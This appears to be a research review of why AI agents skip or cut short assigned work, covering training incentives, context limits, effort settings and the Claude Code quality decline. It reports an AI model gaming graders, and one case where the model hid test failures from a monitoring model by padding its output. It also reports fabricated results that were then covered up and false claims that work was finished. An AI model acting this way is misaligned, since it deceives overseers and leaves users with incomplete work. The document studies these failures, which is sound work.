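**Penalties in training.** Penalties for length, time or cost may have taught the models to stop early, and the habit may now be strong enough to override instructions. A penalty would do no harm if it matched the trade-off a user wants. But Greenblatt often wants an agent to keep going for small gains, which are harder for a grader to measure than the tokens used. He suspects that on tasks like his, the models scored better in training by stopping sooner than he would like. He infers this from the models' behaviour and doesn't claim to know what penalties Anthropic used.

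A model may stop early because it learned in training to finish before its context window filled up, which is close to what developers call context anxiety. Compaction can make a model worse at finishing a task, and some training harnesses may have ended the run when the window was full. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 stop just before it ran out of context, but rarely saw this in Opus 4.6, which had a window of 1 million tokens.

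He concedes that stopping before compaction might be the better strategy on his tasks, in which case he would want the model to give that as its reason. But he doubts it, because Opus 4.6 often stopped when compaction was still unreasonably far off. He suggests that a habit from training with shorter context windows may have carried over.

Some published training methods give models an incentive to finish before a length limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong answer and −1 to an answer that exceeds the maximum length. Suppose a model near the limit has a 10% chance of being right if it answers at once, and that if it continues, it will either finish correctly or run over. Continuing has the higher expected reward only if the chance of finishing correctly is above 55%. If running over scored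 0, like a wrong answer, that threshold would fall to 10%.

**Unreliable decisions.** An agent could often stop early even if it had no preference for stopping, because a long run gives it many opportunities to stop. One mistaken decision to stop ends the run, while a mistaken decision to do more work is much less noticeable. If an agent has 50 opportunities to stop and a 2% chance of wrongly stopping at each, about 64% of its runs will end early.

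Greenblatt tentatively thinks it doesn't account for most of what he sees. He has explicitly told the models to be very thorough, and they still stop early. If their decisions were merely erratic, he would also expect to see them be unreasonably thorough, and he hasn't.

**"Finished" notes passed between agents.** An agent working with others on a project may write in a shared document that the whole project is complete when it has finished only its own part. Agents that read the document later often accept the claim, even when they find evidence against it. Greenblatt doesn't know why agents would err towards believing the work is finished, since they could equally get stuck believing that much more remains. This mechanism can explain how a false claim spreads and persists, but not how the first one arises.

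Developers have good reason to train models not to get caught in endless loops, and models may have generalised that training to any situation that resembles being stuck, so that they stop when progress slows. Greenblatt has sometimes seen models apparently trying hard to avoid loops. This explanation fits the cases in which a model stopped after a period without progress, but he offers no further evidence for it.

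Another user reported the opposite tendency in the same models. When he told Opus 4.6 that he would run a program himself, it prepared to launch the program anyway. When he ended a different conversation by saying he was busy, the model treated this as permission to start the work it had just proposed. The user admits that both instructions were somewhat ambiguous. But a general tendency to stop early would not produce this behaviour, so any tendency to stop probably depends on the situation. A model might start new work too readily and still be poor at finishing a long list.

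### Overload in long contexts

An agent may also skip work because it loses track of what it has to do. *What Working with Agents Is Teaching Me #2*, a personal essay without measurements, argues that apparent laziness is often overload. As a run gets longer, the agent accumulates tool results, outdated assumptions and revised instructions. It starts relying on the most recent or most obvious information, and declares the job complete after losing track of some requirements.

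If overload causes the skipping, agents should skip more as their context grows and do better on small pieces of work. Greenblatt's observation that large undivided jobs cause the most trouble fits this explanation, but it fits a length penalty equally well, because stopping early saves fewer tokens on a small piece of work.

Overload doesn't as easily explain his cases in which models stopped after confirming that a condition was unmet. A model that has just checked the condition hasn't forgotten it, though it may have forgotten other instructions, such as the one to continue until the condition was met.

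Gamage (2026) provides relevant measurements in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. The "omission constraints" in the title are prohibitions, such as a rule against using bullet points, not instances of skipped work. The "commission constraints" are things the model has to include, such as an incident number in every response. Gamage gave models five prohibitions and three requirements at the start of a simulated investigation of a server fault, then checked whether they still followed these rules later in the conversation.

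Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but included the incident number every time. Gamage had results for individual rules from four models and found a significant difference between prohibitions and requirements in three. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules.

This suggests that as the context grows, models can keep following instructions to do something after they stop following instructions not to do something else. It is only weak evidence against overload as a cause of skipped items, because the required actions were short and applied to every response, so the model's earlier responses could serve as reminders. An agent working through a list of files has no similar reminder to open the sixtieth. The conversations also reached only about 35,000 tokens, far fewer than many long coding sessions.

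### Endings learned from ordinary text

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people. In that text, an account of a project usually ends with the project complete. One reader of Greenblatt's observations suggested that agents stop early mainly because they have learned that a closing message usually follows a long struggle and a partial success. Another reader pointed out that training material probably contains many more short examples than long ones, so very long runs would be unfamiliar to the model.

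Neither reader offered a test of this explanation, but it accounts for closing messages that sound complete when the work isn't, and it doesn't require the model to gain anything by saving tokens. It also fits a finding by Aider's developer that a different editing format greatly reduced lazy comments. He suspected that the model associated the format with more rigorous work.

But learned endings alone don't easily explain why a model would stop just before its context window filled up. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning causes early stopping by giving the same long tasks to versions of a model from before and after that training. If both versions stopped early equally often, reinforcement learning would be an unlikely cause.

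### Graders that check only part of the task

A third reader said he had heard that training tasks commonly ask a model to do more than the grader checks. This is hearsay, but published descriptions of agent training show why it could happen. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, explains that many developers reward a model only for a correct final answer, because such rewards are easy to compute and reliable. An agent that reaches the right answer after reading four of 12 documents therefore gets the same reward as one that reaches it after reading all 12.

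Thoroughness is also difficult to grade when a task has no single answer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, notes that fixed grading rules work best for short answers, such as a name, and work poorly for open-ended questions or questions with several answers. Developers can instead have another language model score the report against a list of criteria, but if that model is given only the report, its score may not account for sources the agent left unread.

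When a grader checks only part of the work, a length penalty rewards a model for skipping the rest. Without a penalty or a limit on length, doing an unchecked item doesn't change the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages skipping it. A fixed limit on the length of a run has a similar effect to a penalty, because tokens spent on unchecked work are no longer available for work that the grader will check.

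In Nolan's article, Bengio attributes laziness both to the economic pressure to save computing power and to reward hacking, in which models "take the path of least resistance" despite the rules. His example is a model that fabricates research results against instructions because this is easier, and then covers it up. Such fabrication can earn a higher reward even when there is no penalty for using tokens, if the honest work is likely to fail and the grader can't tell the difference. An agent that opens 11 of 80 files and reports on all of them could be responding to either incentive, and readers can't tell which from the report alone.

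### Reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8

If graders check only part of a task, a model could do better in training by predicting which part. Anthropic found signs of this when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch.

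In one example from early in training, the task was to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. The instructions didn't mention grading, but in its reasoning the model listed the checks "the grader" would probably make.

Anthropic also looked for such reasoning in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates parts of it into short descriptions. Another model then checked whether the descriptions referred to a grader. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, they showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the awareness appeared "exploitative", meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't consider these figures precise. The 5% could be too low because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from each episode, and the 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts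 did mention grading.

In an example from outside training, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards faced a task with two conflicting goals. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the other "likely can't be literally verified by the grader". The unchecked items in the worked example create the same incentive, although here the model was choosing between two goals and did not mention saving tokens.

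The other example, of a kind that Anthropic describes as very rare, involved a harness meant to keep the model from stopping too early. A second model read the most recent part of the transcript and prompted Opus 4.8 to continue if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 concluded that some of the failures did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a lot of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the second model's view. Because it used extra tokens so that it could stop, saving tokens is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

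Anthropic calls the growth in reasoning about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training, because it may mean that the model prioritises appearing to succeed over succeeding. But it reports that the trend "did not translate into more unwanted outward behavior". Opus 4.8 behaved better overall than earlier models and made fewer misleading claims about its success. Anthropic also found no clear cases of the finished model reasoning openly about graders in a similar way.

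In its review of the draft system card, Claude Mythos Preview pointed out that none of the evaluations specifically tested for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. One test could give a model the same long list of items several times, vary the hints about which items a grader will check, and see whether the items it covers change with the hints.

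## How token limits and effort settings change an agent's work

The same model may do more or less work depending on the information in its prompt about remaining tokens, how much reasoning its settings allow, and what the harness keeps in the context window. Providers can change all of these overnight without retraining the model, so their effects are easier to trace to a particular date than those of a length penalty applied during training.

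### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model has no built-in measure of the space left in its context window, so it has to rely on text in its prompt or guess from the length of what it has read. A harness can supply the figure by adding a status line during the run. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* prints one such line, which shows that the agent has used 11,431 of its 50,000 tokens and has 38,569 left. The model reads this line like any other text, so how it responds depends on its training.

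Anthropic automatically gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a count of its remaining tokens. The company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around this model in September 2025. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and moved more quickly to finish its fixes. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

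The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. Cognition doesn't report how large the errors were.

Cognition first tried to correct the behaviour with instructions. Even forceful instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, and the developers had to repeat them at the end of the prompt. They then turned on a test version of the model's 1-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally. An agent that has used 180,000 tokens has 10% of a 200,000-token window left, but 82% of a 1-million-token window.

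This is the most direct evidence that a perceived token limit can make an agent skip work. The agent could use the same number of tokens in both cases, and only the apparent limit changed. But Cognition published no counts of incomplete tasks with and without the larger window, and it was looking for a practical fix rather than running a controlled experiment.

The model also seemed to use tools differently depending on how much space was left in its context window. Early in the window it often ran several commands or read several files at once, and it became more cautious near the limit. Cognition suspects the model learned in training to estimate how many tokens its tool calls would produce. This caution can be sensible, because a single large result could overflow the window. It leads to skipped work only if the agent avoids opening something it was assigned to read.

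### Summaries, fresh starts and newer models

Once the window is full, the harness can compact the history or start a new run with an empty window and a written handover. Developers call the second option a context reset. A reset removes the pressure of a nearly full window, but the new run has only the information in the handover.

Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself without being told to, especially near the end of its context window, and considered letting these notes replace part of the memory system in its agent, Devin. But the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. When Devin relied on them alone, it performed worse and had gaps in its knowledge. In some cases, the model spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

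It is less clear whether newer models still show context anxiety. Greenblatt rarely saw Opus 4.6 stop just before its context ran out. Anthropic also doesn't automatically give most of its other models a running token count, which removes one possible trigger.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, to work through the night. A model that kept stopping early would be hard to use this way. But the article is promotional, and a harness that restarts a stopped agent could also keep work going overnight.

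### Agents that ignore a stated budget

Unlike a context window, a token budget limits the total tokens an agent uses, counting the same text again each time the agent rereads it. Ramp Labs tested whether agents adjust their work to such a budget. It ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, in a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each solution. Once a run had used 50,000 tokens, it ended with the task incomplete unless it received approval to continue.

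The researchers first put a live token counter in the prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. A model can respond to a budget without mentioning it, but success rates, average spending and the number of turns also stayed about the same. Telling the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens had no visible effect either. When given a tool for requesting more tokens, the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

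Ramp Labs suggests that training doesn't reward models for being frugal or teach them how much of a budget a particular decision will use. Some models are trained with length penalties, which do reward frugality, so the first claim can't be true of every model. But a length penalty applies whatever the prompt says, so it can make a model briefer in general without teaching it to adjust its work to a running count of its usage. This might explain why a model trained to save tokens would still ignore a budget.

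The researchers then made the agent choose, when it reached the limit, between continuing and stopping, which meant failing the task. The agent continued 97% of the time when continuing was the default, but only 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options as equal. A small change in how a harness words the choice can therefore matter more than the number of tokens shown.

Ramp Labs also had a separate model, the controller, decide whether to approve more tokens, based on the task and a record of the agent's activity. The test used 100 runs that had reached their limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens. Approving a run that then succeeded scored 1, approving one that failed scored 0, and stopping a run always scored ½. The controller should therefore have approved more tokens only when the chance of success was above 50%.

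The article claims that four of the six controller models approved almost every run, but its accuracy figures imply that all six approved between 53% and 59%. They would have stopped between 28% and 42% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the researchers told them each run's probability of success, all six decided correctly every time, so they could do the arithmetic but judged progress poorly. An outside spending control can therefore leave work unfinished too, though the user can see that it ended the run.

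These results fit Ramp's commercial interest, since the company recommends external spending controls. They also don't answer the main question about task skipping, because every run had the same budget and each task was a single software problem. Ramp Labs measured whether the solution worked, not how many assigned items the agent covered. An agent that ignores its budget while fixing one bug might still skip files when it has 80 to review.

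### Evidence that agents overspend

Research on coding agents has not found that they use few tokens on easy work or stop quickly when a task is hopeless. Agents with a general tendency to save tokens should do both.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in extreme cases. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, so the cheapest runs may have left out something useful, but it levelled off as runs used more tokens.

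The agents often used the extra tokens to repeat work. Runs that used more tokens had many more repeated views and edits of the same file. In models that used a lot of tokens, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all file actions were repeats.

The agents kept working on problems they could not solve, generally using more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The researchers think models can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. Harder problems may also need more exploration before anyone can tell that they are unsolvable, so the extra tokens were not necessarily all wasted.

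Cognition saw context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the model used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. A model may react strongly to a filling context window and still use many tokens overall, because an agent that rereads its history on each pass can use millions of tokens without its prompt ever reaching 200,000.

Agents are also poor at predicting how many tokens a task will use. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting work. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and every model tended to guess too low. The estimates did distinguish, to some extent, between tasks that used many tokens and tasks that used few. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, therefore slightly overstates the problem in saying that agents "are not capable of predicting their own token costs"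 (quoted in Smith, 2026, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*).

An agent may promise a full review and then find halfway through that the job needs far more tokens than it expected. If it also underestimates the space left in its context window, as Sonnet 4.5 did, it has a second reason to cut the job short.

Microsoft found that models can waste tokens even on a one-step task. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that the evaluation team for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, asked 30 models to create a file called HELLO.txt containing the word "HELLO", which takes one tool call and about 50 tokens. Over 50,974 runs, the most wasteful model averaged 3,676 tokens, about 74 times as many.

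Wasteful models searched the folder 96% of the time, although the prompt had already described it as empty. They wrote out their reasoning at length, made plans and checklists for a single action, or chose a tool meant for modifying complex existing code. Smaller models didn't always use fewer tokens. In one family, the large model averaged 160 tokens and a smaller one 485, while the smallest used 3,676. Microsoft didn't name the models.

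Most of these steps would be reasonable in a larger job, and they make an agent look careful. But an agent can write a plan and search a folder at the start of a run and still not do the assigned work.

Users can reduce some of this waste without leaving work undone. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful specification could substantially reduce token use on some of them. An agent that is told which file contains a bug can fix the bug properly without searching for the file.

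### How an agent can waste tokens and still skip work

An agent that wastes tokens can end up skipping work as a result. For example, an agent with a 200,000-token window might have to review 80 files of 2,000 tokens each, with instructions that take up another 10,000 tokens. Leaving aside the agent's own output, reading each file once brings the prompt to 170,000 tokens, so all 80 files fit. If half its reads are repeats, the window is full after 95 reads, when the agent has opened only about 47 different files. It must then compact its history or stop.

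Some of an agent's most important work comes last. In a case study of Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that testing and verification took about 17% of the rounds, and final checks, cleanup and the closing summary took another 10%. If the context window is already crowded by then, the agent has little space left to check its work.

An agent can behave this way without weighing whether more work is worth the tokens. It may search and plan at the start of every job, however long the job is, because its training examples usually began that way. Its decision to stop may depend on other cues, such as a context window that is filling up or a long period without progress. An agent with both habits would do too much work on the first few files and too little on the last ones.

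### Effort settings and the decline of Claude Code

Many agents also have an effort setting. Higher effort usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic tests its models at several effort levels, and the Claude Code team chooses the default, which users can change.

A related feature, adaptive thinking, lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn instead of using a fixed allowance. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) says it became the default on 9 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 became available. On 3 or 4 March, Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.6 fell from high to medium.

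Over the following weeks, users on several sites complained that Claude had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a widely shared GitHub post in which a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* identifies her as Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director. She said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

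#### The audit of 6,852 sessions

Laurenzo's post drew on an audit of another developer's Claude Code logs from 30 January to 1 April 2026. That developer, Ben Vanik, published the audit as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from his data, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

The audit compares three periods:

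| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent also rewrote whole files more often instead of making small changes. Such rewrites made up 4.9% of its changes in the first period and 10.0% in the last.

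These differences are large, and they come from recorded tool calls as well as the user's impressions. But the first period is a small baseline. Its 72 edits without a prior read, at 6.2%, imply only about 1,200 edits in total, compared with about 15,000 in the last period. The work also changed between February, when Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and early March, when he ran between five and more than ten across ten projects. An agent may read less before editing because the work is different, because it already has the code in its context, or because it has become careless.

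An agent that reads less code may be following poor practice, but it has skipped assigned work only if the user told it to read the code first.

#### The stop hook

The audit's most direct evidence of early stopping comes from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the closing message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it kept the agent running with an instruction to continue. To avoid an endless loop, it let the agent stop if the hook had already fired in that turn.

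The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and the audit gives a count of zero before that date. But Vanik built the hook in response to the problem and added each phrase after a specific incident, so it couldn't have caught those phrases before it existed. The total of 173 also doesn't match the audit's category counts, which add up to 149, or its daily counts, which add up to 176.

The categories give a better idea of what the hook found:

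| Category | Count |
|---|---|
| Attributing a failure to something other than the agent's changes | 73 |
| Asking permission to continue | 40 |
| Declaring a stopping point | 18 |
| Calling something a known limitation or future work | 14 |
| Citing the length of the session | 4 |

The first category made up about half of the matches, and some of these statements may have been true. Vanik's rules required the agent to treat every failure as its own doing, so the hook counted even an accurate report of an old bug as a violation. The other 76 matches look more like stopping early or deferring work. Only four mentioned the length of the session, the reason one would most expect from an agent trying to save context space. A model may stop for a reason it doesn't state, but the closing messages give little evidence that the agent was trying to save resources.

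#### Estimating reasoning from logs

The audit attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. This was difficult to measure because Claude Code began hiding the text of the model's reasoning in early March. The audit estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from its signature, a string of characters attached to each block of reasoning in the logs. In 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the text were available, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971.

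By this estimate, the median block was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March, when all the reasoning was hidden. The last figure depends on signatures having kept the same relation to reasoning length after Anthropic changed what it displayed. The visible text may also have been a summary of the model's reasoning, which would make its length an indirect measure even before the change.

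Cherny replied to Laurenzo's post that hiding the text changed only the display and did not reduce the reasoning. By the audit's own figures, most of the estimated fall came before the text was hidden, so the hiding is also an unlikely cause.

Cherny did not dispute that reasoning had become shorter by late February, and named adaptive thinking and the move to medium effort as two changes that would have affected it. The move to medium effort came too late to explain a fall in February. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but it arrived with Opus 4.6. If Vanik switched to the new model when it came out, most of his baseline comes from an older model, and the effect of the setting can't be separated from that of the model in the logs.

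The audit's figures don't clearly support some users' suspicion that Anthropic reduced reasoning when its servers were busy. After Anthropic hid the reasoning, the estimated median amount of reasoning was 18% lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what these users expected. The audit still concludes that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, partly because the median varied more from hour to hour. But the highest hourly median, at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 blocks.

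#### Anthropic's post-mortem

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline in quality to three changes in the company's products. Anthropic had not changed the models or the service other developers use to access them.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found the results less intelligent |
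| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Fewer output tokens | Coding quality fell |

All three changes were meant to save tokens or time, but only the second contained a bug. The lower effort setting worked as intended. Anthropic switched from high to medium effort because high effort sometimes made Opus 4.6 reason for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

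Anthropic announced the new default effort setting in the program and made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. One user on Hacker News didn't notice the change until the output became much worse, and lost perhaps a day of work. Changing a default can therefore reduce the work an agent puts into the same task.

The second change affected the agent's memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so the model can see why it made each edit or tool call. After an hour without activity, the provider no longer has the conversation in its cache and must process it again. Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once at that point, to make resuming cheaper. But a bug removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

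The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The original change was meant to save tokens, but if the agent skipped assigned work in such a session, the model was not doing so to save them. The bug also raised costs, because the altered prompts no longer matched the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

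The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, its newest model at the time, wrote at length, which made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set run later. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

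The agent's coding became worse even though the instruction only limited the length of its messages. A 100-word limit also leaves little room to list unfinished items, though the exception for tasks that need more detail should have allowed a longer message. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent skipped more work or disclosed fewer gaps while the instruction was in effect.

#### What the post-mortem leaves unexplained

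The three changes can account for only part of the audit's findings. The third came after the audit's data had ended, and the second overlapped with only the last week. The first, a lower effort setting, came after the sharpest falls in file reads per edit. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January, for which the logs cover only a few days, to 6.3 the next week, and from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. They fell much less around the change in effort, from 2.5 in the week of 2 March to 2.2 the next week. If lower effort had been the main reason the agent read less, reads should have recovered after 7 April, but the audit stops on 1 April.

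The post-mortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February. That was too late to explain the drop from 21.8 to 6.3, but it could have contributed to the smaller one from 5.2 to 2.8. The best evidence comes from a later exchange on Hacker News. A user who still had problems at high effort sent Cherny the identifiers of five conversations, and Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny said that adaptive thinking appeared to give some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while the company investigated.

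These five conversations show that a model can reason at length on one turn and not at all on another, even when the user has chosen a high setting. The user selected them because they went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. After turning adaptive thinking off, the same user reported similarly poor results, but another user said it made a huge difference.

It is also unclear whether the decline saved any computing power overall. Between February and March, the number of prompts Vanik wrote barely changed, from 5,608 to 5,701, but his agents' requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The audit attributes a five- to tenfold increase to his decision to run more sessions, and most of the rest to mistakes, retries and corrections. It calculated the rest by dividing the total increase by the part due to extra sessions, so its estimate of waste includes the effects of everything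 else that changed in March. Even so, an agent that edits a file without reading it may save a few thousand tokens at first and then use far more repairing the result.

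## Which omissions are harmless and which do damage in high-stakes work

Leaving work out is sometimes sensible. If 50 files are exact copies of one another, an agent gains nothing by reading all of them. Skipping an item is reasonable only if

saving > probability that the item mattered × loss if it did.

The product on the right is the expected loss, the average loss over many decisions of the same kind.

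Suppose an agent is reviewing a company's code. Reading one file costs 5 cents in tokens, and there is a 0.5% chance that the file hides a flaw that would cost the company 20,000 dollars. Skipping the file saves 5 cents but adds an expected loss of 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 dollars, 2,000 times the saving. Skipping it would be reasonable only if the chance of a flaw were below 1 in 400,000, or if the flaw would cost less than 10 dollars.

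At these prices, an agent that opened 11 of 80 files, as in the case Russell described, would save 3.45 dollars and add an expected loss of 6,900 dollars. But if each file carries the same independent risk, there is a 71% chance that none of the 69 unread files contains a flaw. Most users would therefore notice no harm, and someone who judged the agent by a few runs could easily conclude that the skipping didn't matter.

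Skipped work can also benefit one party and harm another. If a customer pays a flat monthly fee, the provider keeps the money saved and the customer bears the loss.

### What changes the expected loss

The simple rule assumes that reading the file would reveal the flaw. If the agent would notice the flaw only half the time, skipping the file adds an expected loss of $50 instead of $100.

A later step may catch the flaw anyway. Suppose tests before release have a 90% chance of finding it, and fixing it at that point costs 200 dollars. The expected loss is then

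0.005 × (0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 200) = 10.90 dollars.

That is still more than 200 times the saving, but it is much less than 100 dollars.

Disclosure affects whether the later step happens. If the agent lists the files it didn't read, the user can read them or delay the release. If the agent claims a full review, the user may skip further tests as unnecessary, which raises the expected loss back to 100 dollars.

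The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A wrong label in a draft takes a few seconds to correct, but a company can't recall customer data once an attacker has copied it.

An average flaw rate can understate the expected loss when an agent skips the hard items. Suppose that 90 of 100 files are simple, with a 0.1% chance of a flaw each, and ten are complicated, with a 4.1% chance each, so the average is 0.5%. If each missed flaw loses 20,000 dollars, skipping ten simple files adds an expected loss of 200 dollars, while skipping the ten complicated ones adds 8,200. A length penalty tends to favour skipping the complicated ones.

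### Systems that skip steps by design

Researchers have built systems that skip steps on purpose. The researchers first measure what happens without a step, and the system runs that step whenever the evidence for skipping it is weak.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, studied a sequence of five model calls. A planner outlines a solution, two executors each attempt it, a verifier checks the attempts and a summariser writes the final answer. The researchers ran each task in full and again with one step removed, and counted the removal as safe if the result scored at least as well as the full run. They prove that it is impossible to tell from records of full runs alone which steps are safe to remove, because those records don't include what would have happened without each step.

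They then trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the work so far, whether skipping the next step would be safe. The system skips the step only if the prediction is favourable enough and a task-specific check also passes. On programming problems, for example, both attempts must pass the available tests before the system can skip the verifier. If either fails, the verifier runs, and the system considers skipping the summariser instead.

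With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the method saved between 8.6% and 31.2% of tokens on six sets of tasks. Accuracy was equal or higher on all six, and only one individual task came out worse. With Mistral-7B, it saved between 19.1% and 25.3%, and no task came out worse. But Mistral solved only 12.8% of one set of mathematics problems even with every step in place, so that set had few correct answers for a skipped step to spoil. The savings don't include the trial runs, which used 43.3 million tokens across the whole project.

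On one set of 100 programming problems, always skipping the verifier lowered the share solved from 63% to 61%. In both lost cases, the executors had written the same faulty code, which the verifier had repaired when it was used. Their agreement made the verifier look unnecessary. An agent makes a similar mistake when it samples a few places in a codebase and assumes the rest are alike.

#### A limit on changed answers

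Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, limit how often skipping a message changes an agent's answer. In their systems, one agent normally waits for a message from another before it answers. Their method measures the agent's confidence without the message and skips the message if confidence is high enough. They set the threshold by testing on earlier questions so that, with high probability, at most 5% of the answers given without the message would have been different with it. If no threshold passes the test, the agent always waits.

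A threshold passes the test only if a true change rate of 5% would have at most a 0.1% chance of producing as few changed answers as were observed. Even if no answers change, the test requires at least 135 skipped questions, because 0.95^135 is just under 0.001.

A system of three agents skipped its verifier on 39.9% of 2,000 new questions. Running the verifier on every question raised accuracy by 12.80 percentage points, compared with 12.55 points when the system skipped some checks. Skipping lost five correct answers that the verifier would have supplied.

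The time saved depended on what the system skipped. On two science quizzes, skipping written messages saved between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds per question. Skipping messages that the agents passed as internal model data saved at most about 0.1 seconds. On a harder test, measuring the agent's confidence used up almost all the time saved by skipping this second kind of message.

The method also found no safe threshold in 10 of its 18 main settings. On school mathematics problems, the agent's confidence hardly predicted which answers a message would change, so the system never skipped a message.

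Even where a threshold passed, the 5% limit applied only to the average. On a test covering 14 subjects, about 3.5% of the skipped answers changed overall, but in engineering 12 of 72 (17%) did. When each subject had to pass separately, the share of questions on which the system could skip the message fell from 40.5% to 11.1%.

A 5% limit may be acceptable for quiz questions, but it is far too loose for the hypothetical code review. To show with the same test that a file's risk was below the break-even point of 1 in 400,000, a developer would need about 2.8 million skipped files, none with a costly flaw. For work like that, reading a file takes much less work than proving it is safe to skip.

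#### Training an agent to leave out its own reasoning

In *Agent-Omit*, Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to save tokens within a run by leaving out its written reasoning on some turns and removing old tool results from its context on others. On an online shopping task, reasoning and tool results made up 97.3% of the tokens, and actions made up the other 2.7%.

The researchers first removed the reasoning or the tool result from one turn at a time. Removing reasoning in the middle of a run often saved tokens without reducing accuracy, but removing it at the start or end did harm. The agent needed the early reasoning to plan, and without the late reasoning it lost track of what it was doing and wrote more to recover. Removing tool results late in a run also hurt accuracy.

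During reinforcement learning, the agent earned an extra reward for the share of tokens it saved, but only if it completed the task. The table compares the trained agent with Qwen3-8B, the model it started from:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 17.75% | 24.56% | 8,281 | 4,356 |
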